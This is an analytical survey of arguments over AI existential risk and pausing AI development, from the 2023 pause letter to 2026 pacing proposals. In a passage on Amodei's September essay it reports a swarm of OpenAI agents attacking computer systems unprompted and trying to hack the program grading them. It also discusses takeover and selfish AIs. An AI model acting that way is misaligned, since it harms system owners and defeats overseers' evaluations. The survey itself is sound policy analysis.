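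Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society relies on is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it, and that much of social order arises without anyone designing it. Frank Knight, another economist, distinguished risks, for which people know the odds, from uncertainties, for which they don't. Cowen gave no percentage in response to Alexander's request, which has no good answer if AI is uncertain in Knight's sense.

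Cowen was partly right about what Alexander left out. Alexander quoted the passage about people arguing themselves into worry and the call to take the plunge, but nothing from the paragraphs between them, where Cowen explains why stasis is impossible and what AI has to offer. Anyone who read only Alexander would think Cowen argued straight from ignorance to optimism.

Other complaints were less fair. Cowen also faulted Alexander for ignoring the idea that people can't make AI safer until they have seen it progress further, but his own original post doesn't include that idea. It is a serious argument and would have answered the question about the plane better, since engineers learned to build safe aircraft largely by flying unsafe ones. The post doesn't mention Knight either, and Hayek appears only in a remark about letting one's "inner Hayekian" take over.

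Much of the reply concerned whether anyone could stop AI. Cowen wrote that chatbots were popular, cheap to run and useful to business and the military, that several institutions already had them, and that there was remarkably little panic in Washington. All this may be true without making AI any safer, an objection Mowshowitz had already made to the argument about China. In his example, which used numbers he didn't endorse, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies if America builds powerful AI first and a 75% chance if China does. He argued that going ahead might then be the better choice, but that people should make it with heavy hearts and not pretend that the 50% is undefined and therefore close to zero.

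### Mowshowitz: are the bad outcomes specific?

Mowshowitz agreed with more of Cowen's post than Alexander did. He thought almost every invention of the past ten thousand years had been good and that people now block far too many new ones. He was happy to apply Cowen's attitude to GPT-4 and had no hope of preventing GPT-5. He disagreed with Cowen about AI that becomes more intelligent than people and much faster, which he regarded as an amazing tool but not only a tool.

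Mowshowitz objected mainly to the word "specific". Cowen treated extinction as one narrow scenario among many, but Mowshowitz thought most outcomes would be bad once the strongest intelligence in the world was no longer human. He thought the good outcomes were the narrow ones, because they need particular things to go right. He found some detailed stories of sudden takeover plausible, but said his worry didn't depend on them.

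The best reply to Cowen's first two premises is that people can often predict the result of a process without being able to predict its steps. A spectator watching Kasparov play a beginner can be sure Kasparov will win without knowing his next move. Mowshowitz used fire as a historical example. Someone could have predicted, vaguely but correctly, that humans with fire would harness more and more of nature, spread across the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on.

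Mowshowitz also made this prediction with hindsight. As an example of early foresight, he cited the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans to have fire because it would let them displace the gods. But people had been using fire for hundreds of thousands of years before any Greek told that story. To answer Cowen's historical claim properly, he would need forecasts that people wrote down at the time, including the wrong ones.

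Mowshowitz also used Cowen's agnosticism against him, arguing that if we really know nothing, we should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and most of them contain nothing that people value. This argument has the same flaw as Alexander's list of a hundred alien visits. There is no neutral way to count possible minds, and developers don't pick one at random. They train AI systems on human writing and select them for usefulness. Counting possible minds doesn't help answer the alignment question, which is whether this process is enough to give the systems acceptable goals.

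Mowshowitz responded to the plane analogy by saying that he wouldn't board, and that if he were told he had to fly some day, he would start working on aircraft safety. Cowen's fourth premise rules out staying on the ground for ever, but it doesn't show that every plane is equally dangerous or that this one has to leave now.

### Whether anyone has foreseen AI so far

*Wizards and prophets of AI* says the deepest crux between optimists and pessimists is how much anyone can know about AI's future. If so, it would help to check how earlier predictions turned out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, did this in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, which Cowen might have found easier to accept than the other replies. Aschenbrenner recalled that a year earlier Cowen had been just as agnostic about whether advanced AI could come soon, and had said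 such forecasts made his head hurt. He pointed out that some people had forecast this correctly, and that many of them, including the researchers who built GPT-3 and then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, were also worried about losing control of AI.

This is evidence against the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Aschenbrenner wanted. The forecasters extrapolated a trend in AI capabilities over the next few years, which falls within the short term that Cowen exempted. Nobody yet has a track record of predicting how superhuman AI would affect society.

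Aschenbrenner's other argument doesn't depend on skill at forecasting. He agreed with Cowen that the future was deeply uncertain and said he wouldn't put much weight on any particular scenario. But he reasoned from Cold War history, as Cowen had asked people to. Early-warning systems had come close to mistaking stray geese for an attack, and he argued that people can want reliable control of nuclear weapons without having a detailed theory of accidental nuclear war. AI might become an even more powerful weapon, he thought, and its makers said they didn't know how to control it reliably. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% over twenty years. He wanted a huge programme of alignment research and thought a six-month pause would achieve little.

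Philosophers still argue for versions of Cowen's first premise. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, responds to Anandi Hattiangadi, a colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. Hattiangadi calls it baseless to say that AI is likely to outsmart people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a smarter one, and anyone who could would have done it already. Häggström objects that by this standard nobody could have grounds to expect an invention before knowing how to make it, yet people have often expected one correctly. Cowen's position is more moderate, since he accepts that AI will transform the world and denies only that anyone can tell how.

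### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Near the end of his reply, Alexander proposed that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He added that anyone who gives a different figure is claiming to know something and should say what it is. He meant the rule to show that Cowen couldn't get a low probability from ignorance alone.

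Assigning a 50% probability to any statement one is totally ignorant about fails as a general rule. At most one of these three statements can be true: AI will kill everyone, AI will leave people alive but powerless, and AI will leave people in charge. If someone totally ignorant gives each of them 50%, the probabilities add up to 150%, but they can't exceed 100%.

Philosophers have long known about this kind of problem. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we give each option an equal chance, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3, but it rises to 1/2 if we describe the options as France and the British Isles.

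One could reply that the list of three countries is simply the better list. Another of Norton's cases closes off that escape. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies somewhere between 1/2 and 2. If every value of the ratio is equally likely, the chance that there is more water than wine is

(2 − 1) / (2 − 1/2) = 2/3

But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2. If every value of that ratio is equally likely, the chance that there is more water than wine is

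(1 − 1/2) / (2 − 1/2) = 1/3

The two descriptions are perfectly symmetrical, so nothing favours one over the other.

Alexander returned to bloxors in a post for subscribers, which readers discussed in the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024). According to one reader, he answered that the rule covers only elementary statements, not compound ones such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". Another reader asked how anyone could tell that a statement is elementary without knowing what its words mean. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a University of Pittsburgh teaching text, similarly argues against relying on the most finely divided list of outcomes, because in many cases no finest list exists or several candidates contradict each other. "AI will cause human extinction" is hardly elementary either, since AI could cause extinction in many ways.

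An example in the same thread shows that a person who says only "50%" could mean very different things. In it, each of 100 bloxors has a 50% chance of being greeblic. If the bloxors are independent, like coin flips, the chance that at least 70 are greeblic is about 0.004%. If instead every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of at least 70 is 31/101, or about 31%.

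Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a state in which we give the same non-numerical degree of belief to every uncertain statement, including a statement and its opposite, and that this degree of belief isn't a probability. If Cowen really is completely ignorant, this supports him against the demand for a number. But it does more to undermine his second premise. Someone in that state must treat "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI will not destroy humanity" alike, so ignorance can't make the first unlikely, and Alexander's criticism holds even without his rule.

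He later relied on the rule much less. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* keeps 50% as the estimate for someone with zero knowledge but adds that nobody is in that position. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, so the estimate starts low, but they also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. By then, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%. He reached that figure by weighing reasons that included the base rate for inventions, which he had earlier used as an example of how little base rates settle.

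His case for stating numbers at all is stronger. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and those might call for different decisions. Good forecasters also show that such numbers can carry information about one-off events, since events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. But their records come from questions about politics and business, where they soon find out whether they were right.

A probability also doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Alexander said it didn't need to, but a reader in the forum thread disagreed and gave the example of a coin. Someone who has seen one flip, a head, might put the chance of heads at 67%, and a tail would lower that to 50%. Someone who has seen 66 heads in 100 flips would give almost the same initial estimate, but a tail would lower it only to 65%. The difference matters when you can wait and learn more before betting. People disagree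 about whether that is possible with AI. Cowen thinks they will learn what they need by going ahead, while Yudkowsky fears they will learn the most important lesson too late to act on it.

### Long arguments and the pull towards disaster

Cowen's third premise holds up better than the first two. He made fun of nine-part arguments built on eight concepts first discussed on LessWrong eleven years earlier. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do in the five-step argument for AI risk, so nine steps at 90% each leave a 39% chance, and nine at 70% leave 4%. Each step may sound convincing, and a longer, more detailed story often sounds more convincing than a short one.

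He also identified a bias that doesn't depend on the number of steps. People who reason forward from scratch tend to find the losses first. In 1800, when most Americans worked on farms, anyone could have seen that machines might put farm workers out of a job, but nobody could have listed the jobs their descendants would do instead. This applies to forecasting Hayek's point that a future can be coherent even if nobody today can explain how.

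Mowshowitz replied that he hardly ever hears anyone argue that doom is likely because destruction is easy. But Cowen was describing a bias, and people rarely cite their biases as premises. Cowen gave no evidence on whether the bias is strong enough to matter. Carlsmith's long argument first led him to put the probability of doom at only about 5%, though he later raised it above 10%. Alexander's estimate fell while he kept arguing, although his two figures don't cover quite the same event.

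Distrust of an argument also doesn't reduce its conclusion to zero. Suppose that a long argument, if it is sound, implies a 50% chance of catastrophe. A sceptical reader gives it one chance in five of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. The reader's overall probability should be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%

So someone who thinks the argument is probably wrong should still put the risk at about 11%. To put it below 2%, they would have to give the argument less than about a 2% chance of being right.

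Radical uncertainty therefore counts most against people who are nearly sure. Yudkowsky, who puts the risk above 95%, has to rule out almost every way he might have misunderstood the situation, while Aschenbrenner, at 5%, only has to think that the people who feel safe might have misunderstood it. In August 2026, during the quarrel over put options, Cowen was still asking on Marginal Revolution how people who expect a sudden and furtive end could be "so clued in to the future now". That is a good question for someone who is sure the end will come that way, but someone who gives it a one in ten chance hasn't claimed to know the future so well.

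### Caution has unforeseeable effects too

If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee a future without it either. A society that held AI back might miss a cure, lose a war or fail to stop some other catastrophe, and would never find out which. Cowen went further and wondered whether a civilisation that lacks the confidence to face more intelligence might perish anyway. Mowshowitz answered that he wanted the kind of civilisation that wants to survive. But he accepted the general point for everything except very powerful AI, and complained that needless caution stops people from building houses, producing clean energy and trying new medicines.

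Economists have rules for making decisions when they don't know the odds. The best known ranks each option by how well it does under the worst odds that seem possible, so it tends to favour caution. If the chance of catastrophe from AI could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, someone following the rule would assume 50%. Cowen could fairly ask that the same rule apply to stopping AI development, whose worst case might also be terrible. People would then have to judge which worst case is worse by comparing scenarios in some detail, and Cowen had told them to distrust that kind of reasoning.

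Cowen's support for alignment research fits his view better than his call to take the plunge on AI does. Such research costs little compared with halting AI, and it could be useful across many different futures, so one can support funding it without knowing which future is coming. Aschenbrenner wanted far more of it and ended by asking Cowen what he would propose. He compared Cowen's fatalism with that of the German health minister. By Aschenbrenner's account, the minister said around 8 March 2020 that nothing needed doing about Covid because it wasn't a worry, and two days later that nothing needed doing because it was inevitable.

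## Whether to pause AI development: the dispute over the 2023 letter

While Cowen and Alexander were arguing over what anyone can know about AI, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) gave people a specific proposal to support or oppose. The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, just after Cowen's post urging people to go ahead with AI.

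### What the signatories asked for

The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly.

During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted measures that would take much longer than six months, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

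The letter's signatories asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, not a halt to all AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated on 31 March that other research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organisations could have trained such a model in those six months.

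The letter was vaguer about how the pause would end. "At least six months" sets no maximum, and the signatories wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive. That is a much stricter condition than showing that a system won't kill everyone. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace us, so people could sign it for very different reasons. The 31,810 signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

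### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), published in Time magazine on 29 March, he said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the signatories, but that they understated the danger and asked for too little.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it with an air strike. *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* adds that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what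 it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The signatories wanted time to write rules before resuming development. Yudkowsky wanted to stop until researchers had solved alignment, because he believes humanity gets only one chance at it.

### Where the bloggers stood

Cowen was the most active opponent. In his 3 April column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage American national security and accomplish very little, and that it could drain talent from some of the country's most innovative companies. He thought that even announcing a voluntary pause would attract regulators and Congress, and that the delay might never end once politicians had taken sides. He also replied to the letter on his blog. According to Mowshowitz, he complained there that the signatories had ignored the politics of their proposal,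 and he took signing the letter as evidence that a person was bad at predicting the future.

Hanson also said no. Mowshowitz reports that Hanson didn't see much risk and pointed out that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. Yudkowsky would have agreed with the second point, but for him it was a reason to stop indefinitely.

The other economists' positions on the letter are less clear. Smith had broadly agreed with Cowen about existential risk that week, but that doesn't mean he opposed the letter. Caplan's bet against the end of the world was a forecast, not a policy position. Mowshowitz's long survey of reactions quotes neither of them, nor Cowen's co-blogger Tabarrok, and lists none of these economists among the letter's supporters.

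Mowshowitz welcomed the letter, with reservations. He didn't think a model like GPT-5 was likely to be an existential threat, and he expected a six-month pause to barely affect the pace of progress. He valued the pause as practice, because labs that had stopped together once would find it easier to do so again when it mattered. He disliked that the letter mixed job losses with extinction, and he thought its standard of proof amounted almost to an undeclared ban. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before releasing it.

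In October 2023, Alexander surveyed a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He sorted the positions into five: a simple pause like the one in the letter, a "surgical" pause timed for when it would help most, a regulatory pause that lasts until a company can satisfy a safety agency, a total stop, and no pause. The organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for the simple pause. Alexander called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the other positions.

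Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* also argues for the regulatory pause in terms meant for libertarians. The argument is that regulation fails in a predictable direction, usually preventing the bad thing but also preventing good things. Alexander's example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since then, and that the commission had allowed no new plants until July 2023. Both claims are too strong. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and reactors ordered before 1975 kept opening for decades. The general pattern is right, though, and Hanson cites the same record as a reason to fear public control of AI.

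### Aschenbrenner's middle course

Aschenbrenner thought the loudest people on both sides were repeating an argument from the pandemic, when one camp wanted endless lockdowns and the other wanted to let the virus spread. He thought a third policy had helped instead, which was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and use masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime.

For AI, his equivalent of the vaccine programme was a billion-dollar effort to get the best machine-learning researchers working on alignment, and his equivalent of masks was independent testing. Labs would let outside auditors examine each powerful new model, and could carry on freely as long as the auditors found no catastrophic risk. Labs would promise not to release a model that could help build biological weapons, or could survive and spread on its own, until it passed safety checks. He preferred voluntary commitments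 to regulation for the time being, but thought governments could later impose the same rules on a lab that refused to join.

He opposed the six-month pause, partly because he thought it would be crying wolf. No model of 2023 was catastrophically dangerous, and he believed that most ways of slowing AI could be used only once. But he expected that a pause might become both justified and possible later, after an AI disaster on the scale of the 11 September attacks or credible evidence from testing that one was close. He didn't think Cowen's policy was realistic either. He argued that society cares about safety and that people would obstruct any company that could say only that its superhuman AI would "probably not" go haywire.

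### What happened next

No leading lab paused AI development. Six months after the letter, its organiser, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to halt work on more powerful models. He blamed a "race to the bottom" that had trapped executives.

The idea returned in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI developers, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which don't yet exist, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

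In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

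The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already publicly opposed the idea.

In November, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, without other companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, and the rest of the company's research continued. In the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

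| Proposal or action | Who would act | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs, or governments if they failed | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky's article, March 2023 | Every country | All large training runs | Indefinitely |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | The American government and others | Nothing yet | – |
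| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | One company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### Would China carry on?

Cowen opposed slowing down largely because of China. On Marginal Revolution he asked why anyone would wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, since the same governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Faster, Please's *No to the AI Pause* argues that losing the lead might be so serious because the first country with human-level AI could use it to build better AI, and might become as dominant as America was in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner agreed with Cowen, and wrote that safe AI requires American dominance.

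Mowshowitz answered in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short to matter. Labs could keep collecting data and improving their methods during the pause, he argued, and any lead that such a short pause could erase wasn't worth much.

Whether he was right depends on the size of the lead. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a six-month delay at least half and perhaps all of it. The loss would probably be smaller, because a follower who learns from the leader's models also slows down when the leader stops.

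The argument about China is strong against a long halt by America alone and fairly weak against a delay of a few weeks. It doesn't count against an international agreement unless Cowen was right that none is possible. One small piece of evidence against him is that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. But a hotline is far from an agreement to slow down, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation at home.

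The objection has hardly changed. Leavy (2026) repeated it in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, within days of Amodei's September essay. The replies have become more detailed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, one of them on chip security.

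Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, took a position much closer to Yudkowsky's in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. His plan addresses the argument about China while still starting with a pause, but nobody has tried it, so Cowen's doubts about cooperation remain largely untested.

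### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Few organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4, so the letter's pause would have needed very little enforcement. Mowshowitz also thought training was the best place to intervene. A big training run is slow and expensive and needs a lot of specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model.

A long halt is much harder to enforce. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. If a training run costs $100 million today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $3 million in five years, and far more people will be able to afford it. This is why Yudkowsky wanted a cap that came down over time. But a falling cap would eventually cover computers owned by universities and ordinary firms. Mowshowitz accepted that government enforcement would have very serious downsides, and said he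 had no idea how to avoid the nightmarish parts.

Aschenbrenner based his version of the objection on arms control. He argued that an agreement is stable if nobody can gain much by secretly breaking it. In the 1980s America and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few hundred more would have changed nothing. When arsenals are very small or technology is moving fast, a country that cheats can overtake everyone else. He thought AI was in this less stable situation, and cited research on the naval treaties of the 1920s that found disarmament had reduced stability.

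This is a good argument against Yudkowsky's treaty, or at least it explains why he thought the treaty would need air strikes. It is a much weaker argument against slowing down together. Developers have less to gain from cheating on an agreement that limits their rate of progress than on one that stops it, provided inspectors can tell how fast each developer is going. Amodei's September plan begins with inspection for this reason. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank regulators work inside the banks they supervise. This is close to what Aschenbrenner proposed in 2023.

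Two events of 2026 bear on enforcement. Parekh recalls that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A government can therefore quickly stop a company within its own borders from releasing a model. Stopping training is harder, because customers notice when a product disappears but can't see what a company is running in its data centre. Later that year, Anthropic unilaterally paused a single training run, though only for a few weeks. Four months earlier, Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the July signatories, had written that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

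### Could anyone end one?

Cowen asked what kind of proof would allow progress to resume. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, Aaronson asked a similar question, and why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. He feared that the letter's reasoning would also have justified pausing the printing press, radio or the aeroplane, and that it could be used to extend a pause indefinitely.

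Mowshowitz defended the proposed length of the pause by arguing that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything, nobody would agree to six years, and one had to pick some number. Before development resumed, he said, he would want a set of robust checks showing that a new system was nowhere near the dangerous threshold. He admitted that the letter's own standard was a problem, because it required developers to be confident that a new technology would do more good than harm, and perhaps nobody could have said that of the printing press.

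He objected to Cowen's claim that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent, because the letter first asked for a voluntary pause, not a government programme. He was right about the letter, but Cowen's column had already addressed this point by warning that a voluntary pause would bring the government in. The signatories had made this more plausible by asking for a government moratorium if the labs didn't cooperate.

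Some people who worry about AI share Cowen's concern. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the debate that Alexander surveyed, estimates a 10% to 50% chance that laws will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. The essay notes that Yudkowsky had already called for such a pause, and that some philosophers have proposed a long period of reflection before humanity takes any irreversible step.

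Nothing since then has tested the prediction properly. The American government lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models after twenty days, so one halt did end. Anthropic's own delay is due to end in January, but the company imposed it and can end it at any time. Cowen's scenario depends on politicians acting, and American legislation has mostly stalled. That may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Cowen had predicted that a voluntary pause would lead to calls for regulation, though he probably didn't expect them to come from the company that paused. Amodei made such a call in the same essay in which he announced the delay, proposing a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs.

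### What six months would have bought

Almost nobody on either side thought a six-month pause would directly do much for alignment. Aschenbrenner said alignment research was going badly, so extra time was worth little until far more good people were working on it. Other opponents pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had plenty of time but no general system to study. Much of the theory they produced then is now widely seen as irrelevant to modern AI.

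Amodei made the strongest version of this case in 2026. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

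Amodei has a stake in this history, since a pause in 2023 would have stopped his own company. But his account fits the prediction Aschenbrenner wrote down beforehand, that a better moment would come. The fear that the letter would be crying wolf has held up less well. Three years later, more than a thousand people at the leading labs were willing to raise the alarm, so the letter didn't make everyone stop listening to warnings.

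Mowshowitz had a different reason for supporting the pause, and it fits the later evidence better. He wanted labs to learn to coordinate before they had to, and wrote that by the time it isn't too early, it is already too late. The signatories of July 2026 said that the world still lacked the technical and political means to slow down. We can't tell whether a six-month pause in 2023 would have produced some of those means or only discussion, because nobody tried one.

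The AI Futures Project has a mathematical model of how AI might speed up AI research, which can be used to estimate how much time a pause would gain. According to Lifland, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities in this model by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the company starts its run in January with better methods than it had in November.

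Two or three days out of 42 is about 5–7%. At that rate, the six-month pause the signatories wanted would have delayed AI by nine to thirteen days. The comparison is rough, because AI was doing little of the research in 2023 and the letter's pause would have applied to every leading lab at once instead of one. But the letter would also have let research continue, and the modelling supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a six-month pause would slow AI by much less than six months.

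In the same model, other kinds of delay appear to be worth more. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both waits in the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
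|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |

The rows don't measure quite the same event, and they all rely on one group's assumptions. But the difference is easy to explain, because delaying one training run doesn't change AI's contribution to research, whereas a waiting period slows every round of the feedback loop. Even the 60-day wait gains only about four months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. That is well short of Amodei's year or two, and even further from the many years Lifland wants.

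### Would stored-up computing power cause a jump?

Aschenbrenner also warned of an overhang. Labs would spend the pause preparing their computers and algorithms for a bigger training run afterwards, so capability might jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. That would be dangerous if, as Yudkowsky's critics thought, people learn about AI's problems by first encountering them in slightly weaker systems.

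A simple model shows how this objection relates to the last one. Suppose that labs normally train a new model every six months, each with twice the effective computing power of the one before, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. A six-month pause cancels one of these runs. Let f be the share of ordinary progress in chips and algorithms that continues during the pause, and let h be its length. Then

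lasting delay = (1 − f) × h

and the first run after the pause has 2^(1 + f) times the effective computing power of the last run before it.

| Progress that continues during the pause | Lasting delay from six months | First step afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 times, as usual |
| 50% | 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 18 days | 3.7 times |
| All | None | 4 times |

The pause that delays AI least also causes the biggest jump. Avoiding the jump requires slowing down chips and algorithms too, which the letter didn't ask for. Lifland's group prefers limits on the computing power companies can use for AI research, which would cover part of what the letter left out.

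Mowshowitz thought the overhang was a real worry for long pauses but too small to matter after six months. In this model he was right that the effect is modest, since at worst two ordinary steps are taken at once. How much that matters would depend on whether something dangerous appeared within those two steps.

No lab has deliberately tested whether a pause creates an overhang, and Anthropic won't begin its delayed run until January. The closest case is OpenAI's recovery from the two-year pretraining failure that gw described. During that recovery, its models' loss began to fall about seven times as fast, as one would expect from an overhang. But OpenAI hadn't stopped on purpose, its rivals kept going, and broader measures of capability show no jump of the same size.

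### The cost of delayed benefits

Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* argues that people advance through trial and error and will have to do the same with AI. On this view, a pause delays both the benefits of AI and what people would learn from using it. Cowen added that AI might help with other existential risks, so delay has its own dangers.

Mowshowitz pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the complaint that a pause would achieve nothing, because if six months without training GPT-5 barely slowed progress, it would also do little harm. He suggested that OpenAI might gain by waiting, since it could use its computers for other work and then train a better model six months later. He wrote that anyone who called the pause a disaster for progress had misunderstood either the proposal or the industry, though he allowed that the misunderstanding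 might be his own.

Cowen can avoid this problem because he expected little from the pause itself and much harm from the politics that would follow. But his objection then depends on the pause becoming permanent, and only slightly on the benefits lost in six months.

AI's benefits matter much more for the longer halts that Yudkowsky and Lifland want. Amodei, who now argues for slowing down, wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, a halt of many years would leave many families in that position. Yudkowsky answers that a cure is no use to people AI has killed, so how long a halt is worth having depends on how likely AI is to kill them.

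## Does the risk argument need a formal model?

Deciding how long to halt AI development means weighing cures and higher incomes against a chance of extinction. Economists usually weigh such tradeoffs with an explicit model, and in the spring of 2023 Cowen complained that people who feared AI had never produced one.

### What Cowen asked for

Cowen made the complaint in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He was responding to Dan Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition will favour selfish AIs, and put the probability of doom above 80%.

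Cowen couldn't see why Hendrycks found the paper so convincing. It was a series of verbal arguments with a few odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine so it could rescue them. Cowen admitted that many of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments too. But evolutionary biology and economics are full of models of selection, and he thought the stakes justified using one. He wanted it to include two assumptions.

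- People choose which AIs to use and recommend, so at least for a while AIs will evolve to please them.
- People can offer AIs contracts. Economists have studied how to pay an agent whose effort the employer can't fully observe, and in some of their models an agent who doesn't mind risk will do exactly what the employer wants.

He also asked how well validated a model should be before a prominent researcher announces a figure above 80%, and offered to talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

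Some philosophers agreed with part of this. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development with domestication and concludes that selection need not favour selfish traits when intelligent planners do the selecting. But it accepts Hendrycks's argument for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. So the dispute is partly about how long people will control the selection, which Cowen had left open with the words "for a while".

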